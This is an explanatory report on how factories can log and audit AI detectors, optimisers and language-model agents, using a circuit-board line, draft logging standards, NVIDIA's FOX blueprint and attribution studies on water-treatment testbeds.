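# Auditability and Evidence Trails for AI in Industrial Operations

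## AI in factories and the records plants already keep

Auditability is the ability to collect and provide the evidence needed to audit how an AI system operates and is used. It now matters in practice because manufacturers use AI to detect faults, look for their causes, propose changes to machines and sometimes make those changes. When a batch of products fails, the company that owns the factory will want to know what the AI detected, what it relied on and who approved any change. Factories kept detailed records of what their machines did long before they had AI, but these records contain almost nothing about the AI's role.

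### A circuit-board line and its records

A circuit-board assembly line is a useful example. Electronics is among the sectors that lead in AI-based inspection, according to Vision Systems Design's *Unlocking AI-Driven Machine Vision* (2026), an interview with the head of the machine-vision company Cognex. On a typical line, a printer spreads solder paste onto bare boards, placement machines set components into the paste, and an oven melts the paste to form the joints. Cameras then photograph every board, and a final electrical test shows whether it works. A joint whose solder never melted completely, which is a common fault, can pass this test and crack months later.

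Engineers usually describe a plant's control equipment in layers, using a scheme called the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators sit at level 0, the controllers of single machines at level 1, line supervision at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3 and business software above that. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) still uses this scheme to sort AI applications. Nine security agencies in seven countries issued the guidance jointly, led by the US and Australian cyber security agencies. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, and although the guidance is for critical infrastructure, a factory has the same layers. The main systems on the circuit-board line divide the work roughly as follows.

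| System | What it does on the line | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure oven temperature, belt speed and printer pressure | Usually nothing lasting; they pass readings on |
| Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Control the machines directly by fixed logic, for example switching on a heater when its zone is too cool | Current values, often with a short list of recent faults |
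| Supervisory control system | Shows operators the state of the line and passes on their commands | Commands and changes of setting, with time and user account |
| Alarm journal, usually part of the supervisory system | Lists conditions that need attention | When an alarm began, when someone acknowledged it, when it cleared |
| Manufacturing execution system | Releases orders, selects the recipe and follows boards by serial number | Which board went through which machine, with which materials and test results |
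| Historian | Collects sensor and control values in one database | Time-stamped series, often going back years |
| Safety system | Stops equipment when a guard opens or the oven overheats | Which safety function tripped, and when |

Lecture notes by LMU (2026) on the US government's guide to securing operational technology list the safety system as a separate type of system, used for emergency shutdown. This separation limits what a mistaken AI can do, as long as nobody gives the AI access to the safety system. CISA is unusually firm that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But the safety system only guards against danger, so it would not stop an AI from running an oven five degrees too cool, which endangers nobody but can ruin a day's production.

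Suppose that at 14:07 the inspection cameras detect dull joints on several boards, and an AI system proposes raising one oven zone from 245 to 250 °C. The shift engineer agrees and enters the new value at 14:12. The alarm journal now contains an alarm for a high defect count, and the supervisory system has logged the setting change under the engineer's account. The historian has the temperature curve, and the manufacturing execution system has the serial numbers and test results of the boards processed before and after the change. A quality engineer can use these records to reconstruct what the oven did almost minute by minute.

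The records don't show that the idea came from an AI, so a reader would assume it was the engineer's. They also don't show which images the AI used, which version of the model was running, or whether the AI had considered a worn heater or a bad batch of paste as the cause. CISA advises plant companies to configure logging so that people can trace AI decisions, and to give the AI an identity in the log distinct from ordinary users and machines. A separate identity would show that the idea came from the AI, but not why the AI proposed it. In the same guidance, CISA warns that a robust audit trail of AI-driven decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulation requires one.

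### Detectors, optimisers and agents

How much is missing from a plant's existing records depends on the kind of AI. The simplest kind is a detector, which flags things that look abnormal. Examples include vision software that classifies solder joints and anomaly detection models that learn the usual pattern of oven temperatures and motor currents and flag departures from it. A detector outputs a label or a score, which has no effect on the line until someone connects it to an alarm or a reject gate.

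An optimiser uses recent defects, the board design and the humidity in the hall to compute the temperatures or pressures that should give the fewest faults. It then displays these settings or writes them into the control system. If it writes them directly, an error can affect hundreds of boards before anyone inspects one. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

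A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, plans a series of steps and calls on other software to carry them out. It works with text as well as numbers. If an engineer asks why defects rose after lunch, the agent could query the historian, read the maintenance notes, compare paste batches and draft a work order. The steps differ from case to case, and they can differ between two runs on the same question because developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output.

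CISA places predictive models, which include most detectors and optimisers, typically at levels 0 to 3, close to the machines. It places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, in business software, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how widely factories use each kind of AI. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Survey* (2026), from a US trade body, 76% of manufacturers reported using vision systems and 66% machine learning, but the published account gives no sample size. Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, a consultancy survey of more than 140 manufacturers, puts machine learning at 42%, generative and agentic AI together at 40%, and "physical AI / closed-loop systems" at 18%. The last category is the closest in either survey to optimisers that act on the process themselves, but it also includes other systems. The 40% figure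 does not show how many firms use agents, because it presumably includes firms whose staff use a chatbot to summarise manuals. Deloitte also found that firms had scaled only about one in five use cases across sites or the whole enterprise.

Both surveys come from organisations with an interest in the technology, and their respondents are probably keener on AI than the average manufacturer. Other sources are less enthusiastic. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, which draws on interviews from December 2024 to April 2025, calls adoption in the EU "modest and highly fragmented". Salikhov's *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in EU Industry* reports that 17.27% of enterprises had at least one AI technology in 2025, up from 6.93% in 2021.

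*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Only 3% said that their organisation was scaling AI agents in manufacturing, the lowest share among eleven business functions; the highest was IT, at 12%. The 3% figure understates use among manufacturers because respondents also came from banks, insurers and law firms, which have no factories. Respondents from advanced manufacturing, such as car and semiconductor companies, reported agents in the manufacturing process.

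Agents in factories mostly coordinate work. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes agents that help decide what needs attention, which technician should go, which part the job requires and when a person should review a recommendation. It distinguishes this work from controlling the machines. Coordination still has physical consequences. An agent that sends the only oven technician to the wrong machine affects the boards even though it changes no settings. Engineers also use agents to program factory automation. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) is a case study at AKE Technologies, a small firm that builds robotic automation for manufacturers, where four developers solved programming tasks with and without AI.

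### Logs, explanations and audits

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on the logging of AI systems, defines a log as a store of entries about an AI system's events. This is narrower than everyday usage, in which people often use "log", "explanation" and "audit" for the same thing. An entry might hold a time, a source, a type of event and some content, such as a model's input or output. People can write entries as well as machines, so an operator's note that she rejected a proposal belongs in the log. Leon Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the standard had reached its final-draft stage by June 2026 but was not yet final.

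The draft defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. A company can audit itself, a customer can audit a supplier, and a certification body or government agency can audit either. Auditability is the capability defined at the outset, and a plant company can have it for years without an audit.

An explanation is an account of why the AI produced a given output, such as "Dull joints suggest too little heat" for the oven proposal. It may be faithful, meaning that it identifies the inputs and steps that produced the proposal, or it may be a plausible story that the system generated afterwards. To check it, an auditor needs the separate log entry that lists the images and readings the AI received. On the example line, an auditor might take fifty oven changes from the past quarter and check whether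 an authorised person approved each one, which the logs alone could show. To judge whether the changes were sensible, the auditor also needs to know what happened to the boards.

A decision record is the set of log entries that a plant links for one AI decision, from the detection to the outcome. The outcome is what people later establish about the product, machine or process independently of the AI's claim, for instance by cutting a joint open. An evidence trail is the series of these records over time, kept so that a third party can reconstruct what happened.

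### Four permission steps

An AI system's authority over the line can take four degrees, or permission steps.

- **Observe.** The AI watches live data and changes nothing. Engineers often begin in shadow mode, in which the system records what it would have done.
- **Recommend.** The AI shows the operator a proposal, and the operator carries it out or ignores it.
- **Act after approval.** The AI prepares the change and makes it once a person has agreed.
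- **Act alone within set limits.** The AI makes the change itself, for example anywhere between 243 and 252 °C, and has to ask for anything beyond.

Each permission step applies to a type of action, so one system can operate at several steps at once. The same agent might file maintenance tickets alone, order spare parts after approval and only recommend oven temperatures. An override occurs when an operator rejects, changes or reverses what the AI proposed or did. Overrides are possible at every step above observation, but at the last step they happen after the AI has acted. CISA advises plant companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, which here means using the last step sparingly.

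### The argument for recording

Some plant companies and data-centre owners have widened an AI system's permissions in stages. The case for letting records govern that process rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can fully verify a learned system before it goes into use.
2. A decision to widen its permission must therefore rest partly on how it performs in supervised operation.
3. Supervised operation yields usable evidence only if the plant records both the AI's decisions and their outcomes.

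If all three hold, a company without decision records from its plants has no good grounds for widening an AI system's permissions. Having records is not sufficient, because even excellent records may contain a reason to refuse.

The closest published argument to this one is van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* (February 2026). They want autonomy to increase through validation stages, with a check between what an agent proposes and what the plant executes, and complete audit trails before any agent acts alone. The paper is an industry manifesto and includes no supporting measurements. Its lead author works for a software vendor, and the consortium promotes digital twins (software models kept synchronized with real equipment).

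The premise about verification has better evidence, although it comes from a neighbouring field. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software engineering. Tests and code analysis caught particular faults but could not establish that an output did what was intended. One safety-regulated company had built a set of agents that assessed the risks of malfunctions. The agents remained an experiment because safety-related use required documented limits on the tool's behaviour, which a system with varying output could not provide. All the companies that gave agents bounded tasks had people check the results. Software is also a favourable case, because a computer can run the code to see whether it fails, whereas the only comparable test of a proposal to heat an oven is to heat it.

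Still, "fully verify" is a strict standard that few PLC programs of any size would meet either. A vision model with frozen weights gives the same answer to the same image every time, and engineers can test it on many thousands of boards before installing it. But they cannot test it on next year's board designs and solder pastes. CISA lists this problem, model drift, among the main risks of AI in operational technology. So the premise is strong for agents but weaker for a narrow detector on a stable product.

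The premise about supervised operation is more open to doubt. Permission could rest on hard limits instead of a track record. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley themselves want proof that an agent cannot break critical rules, "Architecturally, not through monitoring." If the oven's PLC refuses every value outside a safe band, the company may not need to trust the AI very much. These limits cap the damage, but many settings inside the band can still produce bad boards. Supervised performance may also be a poor guide to unsupervised performance. While the engineer at the oven is catching mistakes, good results are partly due to her and may not continue without her.

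A plant could also learn something useful without recording any decisions, by comparing scrap rates before and after installing the AI. If it does want the outcome of each decision, it won't have one for proposals that were never carried out. If the engineer rejects the proposal to raise the temperature, the plant won't solder any boards at 250 °C that afternoon, so the record cannot show whether the AI was right.

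## What one decision record contains

A decision record has to let someone who was not on the shift work out what the AI claimed, what information it had, what people and machines then did, and whether the claim was right. The detection, evidence, action and outcome parts of the record cover these in that order. One missing field, such as a threshold or the age of a reading, can make one of these impossible to work out.

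### Detection

For a solder joint, the detection entry needs the time, the board's serial number, the position of the joint and the machine that took the picture. Without the time, an engineer cannot find the matching oven and printer data in the historian. On a board with two thousand joints, a repair technician who has only the serial number may find a different fault and count it as confirmation.

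Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose the inspection software flags every joint that scores above 0.70. The score belongs in the entry because "defect" alone doesn't show whether the joint scored a marginal 0.71 or a 0.99. The threshold belongs there too, because engineers adjust it. If the line flags twice as many boards in June as in May and nobody logged the threshold, readers of the log can't tell whether the boards got worse or someone made the detector stricter.

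The model version entry has to identify more than the trained model. At the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Siemens and the chip company NVIDIA are demonstrating a system that prepares optical inspection before the first real board exists. It builds a virtual "golden board" from design data as the reference and generates synthetic images of good and defective boards to set up the inspection machines. According to *Siemens и Nvidia научат ИИ искать дефекты на платах ещё до запуска* (2026), a Russian news report, Siemens eventually wants to change processes at the factory three to five times a week. At that pace, the entry must also identify the reference board and the inspection program, or nobody will know later which combination was used to inspect a particular joint.

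### Evidence

The evidence part lists the information that the AI had when it made its claim or proposal. It should identify the image files, the start and end of each sensor window, the interval between readings and the revision of each document. An entry such as "recent oven data" is too vague. When the AI turns out to be wrong, an investigator needs these details to tell whether the model misjudged good data or drew a reasonable conclusion from bad data, such as readings from a faulty sensor, which retraining the model would not fix.

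A decision record includes the sensor's calibration state and the age of its data because either can explain a bad recommendation. If a temperature probe reads four degrees low, the AI may propose more heat for an oven that is already hot enough. A reading that was correct twenty minutes ago can also mislead the AI if the oven's temperature has since changed.

NVIDIA's *Building an Analysis AI Agent for Industrial Alarm Management* describes a design for an agent that gathers this kind of evidence. The agent receives one alarm with its sensor data, looks up the machine's history, the relevant instructions and similar past cases, and runs specialist checks such as anomaly detection. It returns an "evidence package" containing an observation, a hypothesis about the root cause, a remedy, a recommended action and a supporting trace. Most of the package is conclusions, so an auditor would have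 to look in the trace for the underlying readings and documents. The agent can also read scanned instructions using text recognition. The record should keep both the scan and the extracted text so that an auditor can distinguish a misread digit in a temperature from bad reasoning.

The record should also include failed searches, so that a reader can distinguish a search that found no earlier cases from one that returned nothing because the database timed out. An entry for an image proves that the AI received it, but not whether the image influenced the result.

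### Action

The action part covers what the AI could have done, what it was allowed to do and what happened. For a suspect board, the options might be to pass it, repair it or scrap it. For the oven in the earlier example, they might be to heat one zone, slow the belt or wait for more boards. If the log omits the options the AI rejected, a reader can't tell whether it rejected a cheaper remedy or never evaluated one.

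The record of each limit check needs to include the limit as well as the result, for instance 250 °C against a maximum of 252 °C. If the log holds only the new setting, an auditor can't tell whether the check ran or the setting just happened to be within the limit.

The approver's entry should record the person and the AI separately. In a companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers are converging on "on-behalf-of" delegation. The agent proves its identity and permissions, and stays identifiable as an agent instead of acting under the user's name. The log on the example line would then show that the agent entered 250 °C on behalf of the shift engineer.

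A logged command is evidence that software sent an instruction, but the machine may never have received it or carried it out. Confirmation should come from the machine and, if possible, from a second device, such as a temperature probe in the oven. If the joints stay dull after the command and no confirmation exists, the engineers can't tell whether the extra heat didn't help or was never applied.

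### Outcome

The outcome part has to record both whether the AI was right about the fault and whether the action helped, because one can be true without the other. For example, a technician may confirm that the joint was bad, but find that the printer repair the AI recommended changes nothing.

The entry should state who checked, when and by what method. The method matters because a weak joint can pass the electrical test, so a pass is poorer evidence than an X-ray or a cut through the joint. A second AI's verdict does not count as an outcome. If it examines the same image as the first, glare on the solder can mislead both.

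Repair can destroy the evidence of a fault, so the technician has to examine a solder joint before resoldering it. Other outcomes become known months later, when a customer returns a product. The record therefore has to stay open to additions, and it needs separate entries for "not yet known" and "nobody checked". A plant that files both under "no fault found" will misjudge its detector, because it will count real faults as false alarms and missed faults as correct passes.

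If decision records leave out outcomes, a plant can count how often its engineers agreed with the AI but not how often the AI was right. Outcomes also matter for agents that learn from old cases, such as NVIDIA's alarm agent, which looks for similar past cases. If the old records contain only recommendations and not what fixed the problem, the agent may present an untested remedy as a proven one.

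### A complete record

*How NVIDIA Factory Operations Blueprint Coordinates AI Agents to Investigate Production Issues* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a workflow that shows how one record can draw on many systems. The blueprint, called FOX, is a reference architecture for a "factory manager agent" that works on top of existing factory systems and directs specialist agents. Developers connect the plant's data and tools and define which decisions an operator must review.

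The page's summary, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, describes an example from a circuit-board line. Optical inspection raises an alert, an agent reinspects the spot, and a robot takes the board to rework. Another agent investigates the cause and produces a PDF report with evidence and a recommended corrective action. NVIDIA demonstrated the transport agent with a robot simulator and common robot software.

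The record below applies the four parts to this workflow. Its values are invented for illustration, as are the two human approvals, since each plant decides where to require them. Every entry has the decision number D-417 and concerns board 88213. The stencil is a metal sheet with openings through which the printer presses solder paste onto the board.

| Entry | Made by | Content (illustrative values) | Builds on |
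|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection | Optical inspection machine | 10:02:14. Joint U7-12, score 0.81, threshold 0.70, inspection program 14, golden board 3, image A1 | – |
| 2. Evidence | Inspection agent | 10:02:19. Images A1 and A2 (new close-up), camera calibrated 6 days ago, model 3.2. Verdict: too little solder | 1 |
| 3. Action: proposal | Factory manager agent | 10:02:24. Options: pass, rework, scrap. Proposes rework. Limit: at most 2 reworks per board, none so far | 1, 2 |
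| 4. Action: approval | Operator 31 | 10:03:05. Approves rework | 3 |
| 5. Action: command | Transport agent | 10:03:07. Robot job R-552: take board to rework bench 1 | 4 |
| 6. Action: confirmation | Robot; scanner at the bench | 10:06:40. Robot reports job complete; scanner reads 88213 | 5 |
| 7. Evidence | Root-cause agent | 10:15:10. Printer pressure 09:30–10:02, paste volumes of the last 40 boards, oven curve, cleaning note M-88 (3 days old). Search of paste deliveries failed | 1, 2 |
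| 8. Action: proposal | Root-cause agent | 10:16:02. Likely cause: blocked stencil opening. Also considered: low pressure. Recommends cleaning | 7 |
| 9. Action: approval | Shift engineer | 10:20:30. Accepts; orders cleaning, work order W-90 | 8 |
| 10. Outcome: joint | Rework technician | 10:31. X-ray before repair: too little solder. Joint resoldered | 6 |
| 11. Outcome: cause | Maintenance technician | 11:05. Opening for U7-12 partly blocked; cleaned. No repeat in the next 200 boards | 9 |

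The AI systems made two claims, one about the joint and one about the cause. The X-ray settles the claim about the joint. The evidence for the cause is weaker, because the technician looked only at the opening the agent had named. Other openings might have been just as dirty without causing bad joints, and the technician could check this by inspecting a few of them. The agent also never ruled out bad paste, because its search in entry 7 failed.

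FOX's PDF report would correspond to entries 7 and 8. People can read a PDF easily, but software cannot easily search a thousand of them for every decision made by one model version. The agent also writes the report before anyone has opened the printer, so the report cannot include the outcome.

The published benefits of FOX are vendor claims. NVIDIA estimates that agents that plan production cut costs by up to 20%, and that virtual preparation cuts time to market by up to 40%. NVIDIA's first announcement of the blueprint, *NVIDIA Factory Operations Blueprint Gives Factories a New AI Brain*, lists four Taiwanese manufacturers as the first users. One of them, Foxconn, projected an 80% improvement in root-cause analysis time. That projection covers speed but not accuracy, and only outcome entries could show whether the faster answers are correct.

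### Joining the entries

Each system in the table numbers its own records. The inspection machine numbers images, the robot numbers jobs and the maintenance system numbers work orders. Matching these records by time can fail because two parallel lines may flag boards within the same second. It is more reliable to use two shared identifiers, the serial number for the board and the decision number for the case. Every request from one system to the next must include the decision number. If the robot's controller has no field for it, the connecting software must record that job R-552 belongs to decision D-417.

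The log needs an identifier for each running copy of an agent and an entry showing which system started it. A name like "root-cause agent" isn't enough, because it may refer to a different copy each time. Bengio and colleagues point out that software increasingly creates short-lived agents for single tasks, then copies or deletes them, which makes permanent credentials impractical.

Identifiers show which entries belong together but not how one led to another. A provenance graph supplies these links. The usual standard is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic kinds of node:

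- An **entity** is a thing, such as an image, a sensor window or a report.
- An **activity** takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as an inspection does.
- An **agent** bears responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, a company or a program, so the operator in the table is also an agent in this sense.

Labelled arrows connect the nodes. In the example, the second inspection *used* images A1 and A2, its verdict *was generated by* that inspection, and the transport agent *acted on behalf of* the operator. An auditor can follow the arrows back from the cause report to the printer data. If the plant discovers that a camera was out of focus for a week, it can also search forward from that camera's images to find every verdict and repair that depended on them.

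The PROV graph is only as complete as the entries that the systems supply. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a way to avoid relying on each agent to log its own steps. It describes an application as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, with rules for what may happen in it. A separate layer, the agent mesh, handles the interactions relevant to these rules and produces the audit events. The application graph defines what the application may do and the PROV graph shows what it did, so comparing the two could reveal unauthorised steps. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of selected mechanisms, but even a finished version would not record a technician carrying a board to the bench by hand.

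Someone also has to be in charge of the whole trail. Bengio and colleagues assign this role to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents. In a FOX installation, that would be whoever operates the factory manager agent, presumably the plant company or a contractor.

### Missed faults and rejected proposals

A log that records only detections has no entry for a fault the AI missed. Suppose an optical inspection system examines 10,000 boards in a week and flags 200, of which 120 prove defective. The plant can calculate that 60% of the flags were correct, but it cannot calculate recall, the share of all defective boards that the AI caught, because it does not know how many of the 9,800 unflagged boards were defective.

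A second inspection like the one in FOX can remove false alarms but cannot find missed faults, because it examines only what the first inspection flagged. The Siemens project aims to cut false alarms by 40%, which the Russian report describes as a target and not the result of an independent trial. A plant could reach such a target just by making its detector less sensitive, and would then miss more faults without noticing.

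The plant can estimate the number of missed faults by checking passed boards at random. Suppose technicians X-ray a random 400 of the 9,800 passed boards and find two defective. That rate of 0.5% suggests about 49 missed boards in the week and a recall of 120 out of 169, or 71%. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only two defective boards. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 175 missed boards, which puts recall between about 40% and 95%. Checking more boards would make the estimate more precise.

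Vendors' claims about recall depend on the same kind of check. NVIDIA's first FOX announcement reports 99.6% defect recall and 78% fewer escapes (defects that slip through) for a system that the firm Spingence is developing for the manufacturer Cooler Master. It does not explain how the missed defects were counted. If the count came from a test set of known defects, the recall figure may not hold for new ones.

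For random checks to work, the log needs a short entry for each item the AI passed, with its score. This separates boards that passed from boards that nobody inspected because a camera was down. When a customer returns a board, engineers can also look up whether the faulty joint scored 0.69 or 0.02. A score just under the threshold suggests the threshold is too high, while a very low one suggests the model doesn't recognise this fault. The log should also record why a technician checked each board, because if technicians mostly check boards that look suspicious, the defect rate among the boards they check will be higher than among passed boards in general.

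Rejected proposals need entries for a similar reason, whether an operator turned them down, a limit check blocked them, or the AI dropped them. A log of completed actions omits them, so every proposal appears to have been accepted. As the earlier example showed, nobody can observe how a rejected oven setting would have affected that afternoon's boards. A rejected claim about a fault is easier to test. If the operator overrules the AI and passes board 88213, a technician can still X-ray the joint to find out who was right.

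### The draft logging standard

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems that it classes as high-risk. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose author is developing a logging tool, explains that the Act states the logs' purposes but prescribes no fields or format. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 would fill part of this gap for AI systems in general.

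ISO/IEC divides the triggers for a log entry into three groups. Triggers from operation include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their results. Triggers from automated monitoring include attacks designed to fool the model, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended range, and model drift. The third group comes from human oversight and covers manual interventions and audits. On the circuit-board line, a board type new to the detector would count as an input outside its intended range, and an operator's override would count as a manual intervention.

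None of the triggers named in the draft's contents covers an ordinary board that passes without comment or a product that a customer returns a year later. The draft doesn't exclude these cases, since it also lets plants log continuously or on a schedule. But a plant that used the trigger list as a checklist could comply with it and still have no data on missed faults.

The draft separates the information a log must contain from the information it should contain. Besides the time, source, event type and content, an entry can carry a severity indicator, which helps engineers filter the log. A non-binding annex gives an example of an information model and data structure. The draft also requires logging functions to support links between related entries, but only where the links are needed for risk management, fit the system's purpose and are technically feasible. A plant could use those conditions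 to argue that it doesn't have to link a robot's job number to an inspection image.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* may have been published since Leon Smith reported on the final draft in June 2026. The European standards catalogue StandICT.eu lists it as a final draft, but the entry is undated. Another catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition. The committee may have changed the requirements since the 2025 draft described above.

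The European draft prEN 18229-1 deals with logging under the AI Act and refers to the draft ISO/IEC 24970, according to *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. It distinguishes changes inside the AI system, such as in sensor values or performance, from changes in its users or environment. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's December bulletin, reports that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to gain official recognition under the Act.

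### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The third, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. This is stricter than ISO/IEC's definition, which covers only collecting and providing the evidence. A folder of unconnected logs might meet the ISO/IEC definition, but it would not meet the Singapore principle if nobody could put the events in order.

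The principle is also more specific about what to log. Bengio and colleagues want developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should show how the agent broke its goal into parts, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. The passage doesn't require anyone to establish outcomes independently of the agent, and it doesn't cover faults that the agent never noticed. The report is about agents, so it is less useful for a simple detector, where missed faults are the main problem.

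An auditor can check a company against the clauses of a finished standard, while the Singapore report is voluntary guidance. For a factory that uses AI agents, the Singapore list is the better starting point for deciding what to record, and the ISO/IEC draft is more useful for designing the log.

### The cost of recording

Engineers can object to complete logging, and ISO/IEC concedes in the draft's introduction that logging adds complexity and cost, that it can slow the AI system down, and that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". Speed matters on a factory floor. NVIDIA's design gives the alarm agent only seconds to answer because an operator is waiting.

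For the circuit-board line, images would take up most of the storage. If each of the week's 10,000 boards needs twelve 5 MB images, they fill 600 GB. Keeping images of only the 200 flagged boards and the 400 random checks takes 36 GB. A one-line entry for every passed board adds a few megabytes. These figures are illustrative, but text will take less storage than images on almost any line.

The draft requires companies to consider risk when they decide which events to detect and log, and to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They can also vary the level of detail, for instance by logging more often during a cyberattack. A plant could keep all its images for a few days and save the relevant ones permanently after an alarm. This wouldn't preserve images of a fault that caused no alarm, which is another reason to keep a random sample.

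The uncertainty about future needs is harder to deal with, because a plant cannot recover data that it never collected. Keeping raw inputs partly helps, because engineers who have the original image and the frozen model can rerun the detector to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time. This works less well for a language-model agent, whose steps may differ on the second run, so its intermediate steps need to be logged as they happen. Storing more data also increases the security risk. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs can become targets for attackers because they may contain sensitive inputs. FOX can run entirely on a computer inside the plant, which keeps images and prompts within the factory network but does not protect them from someone who already has access to that network.

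The objection holds for logging everything, but it has little force against the four-part record, because the text fields cost little to store and the record's purpose is clear from the start. Labour is the bigger expense. At two minutes per X-ray, checking 400 passed boards takes more than 13 hours a week. A plant that makes cheap products may reasonably decide to check fewer, though it will then know less about what its AI misses.

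## Whether the recorded evidence is what the AI relied on

The evidence part of a decision record lists the inputs the AI received. An agent can receive forty documents and base its answer on one, so this list does not show which inputs the AI relied on. The record may also contain the reasons the AI gave, and the AI may have cited a different document there. People use the word "evidence" for the inputs received, the inputs that influenced the output, and the stated reasons.

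A plant can directly log only the inputs the AI received, because they pass through software that can copy them. An input was influential if a different value would have changed the output, so identifying influential inputs requires working out what the AI would have done with different values. Stated reasons are easy to store as text, but storing them doesn't show that they are true. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mere rationalisations from explanations that can be tested. If an explanation correctly names the solder paste readings as the reason, changing those readings should change the output.

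### Estimating which inputs mattered

Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to one output. Several use Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. For an AI system, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the change in the model's score.

A detector might use an oven's temperature and belt speed to score how abnormal the oven looks. With typical values for both, the score is 0.10. Replacing only the temperature with the actual value from a suspect batch raises the score to 0.30, and replacing only the belt speed raises it to 0.20. Replacing both raises it to 0.90, because boards that pass quickly through a cool oven may come out with unmelted solder.

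The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Temperature adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after belt speed, so its value is 0.45. Belt speed adds 0.10 or 0.60, which averages to 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the whole rise in the score. For n inputs, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), where w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

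Here v(S) is the score when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and all others have typical values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. The weight w(S) is the share of orderings of all the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With 30 sensors, an exact calculation would need about a billion model runs, so software such as SHAP estimates each sensor's contribution from a sample of combinations. The result also depends on which sensor readings count as typical. Some combinations of readings, such as a pump that is off while water flows through it, may never occur in a real plant, and the model's score for them means little. The record should therefore name the attribution method and its settings along with the result.

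For inspection images, attribution is usually shown as a heat map, which colours each pixel by its estimated importance. If the map for a supposedly bad solder joint is brightest on a label printed beside it, the model has probably learned the wrong cue. A map that is brightest on the joint is harder to interpret, because the model may have responded to the shape of the solder or to glare on its surface. Saliency maps, a common type of heat map, also change noticeably when the image changes slightly.

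Attribution describes the behavior of the model, not the plant. Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), a white paper based on interviews with 36 experts, 21 of them from Siemens, notes that explanation tools can identify the factors that lead a model to a decision but not causal relationships in the data. For example, if a temperature probe has a loose wire, its reading may well receive the highest attribution even though the oven is working perfectly.

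### Tests on a water-treatment plant

To test whether sensor attribution finds the source of a problem, researchers need cases where they already know the source. Many use data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, which *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes as purifying water in six stages. The testbed's operators falsified sensor readings and actuator values, and labelled when and where each attack occurred.

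*WaXAI* (2024), by Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu from the University of Bristol, used these data. Communications of the ACM describes the study in *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*. *WaXAI* combined two anomaly detectors, ECOD and DeepSVDD, and attached up to four explanation methods to each, including SHAP. Together, the detectors flagged 40 of 41 attacks in 946,722 records. ECOD caught more attacks than DeepSVDD but raised more false alarms. The paper also compared the explanation methods, but the 40 out of 41 result measures only detection, and a detector can raise an alarm at the right moment while its explanation points to the wrong pump.

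In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) measured how often the explanations identified the right component. They tested five detectors and eight attribution methods on 156 manipulations from a water-distribution testbed, a simulated chemical plant and SWaT. Most of the detectors predict the next value of every sensor and actuator, so the simplest attribution method ranks components by prediction error. The detector that did best on this measure caught 103 attacks. The manipulated component ranked first in 40 of them (39%) and in the top ten in 70. SHAP and similar methods did no better when applied at the moment of the alarm. An earlier paper had reported success in eight out of ten attacks, but it covered only those ten of the SWaT attacks.

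Poor timing explains some of these failures. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down a purification step, and the detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later. By then, many other sensors had moved away from their expected values. When Fung and colleagues used a data window that began with the attack, the manipulated component's average position under one method improved from the top 25% of the list to the top 11%. When an alarm sounds, operators don't know when the problem started, but an investigator can often find out later from the historian and repeat the attribution. That requires the sensor data from before the alarm and a copy of the detector.

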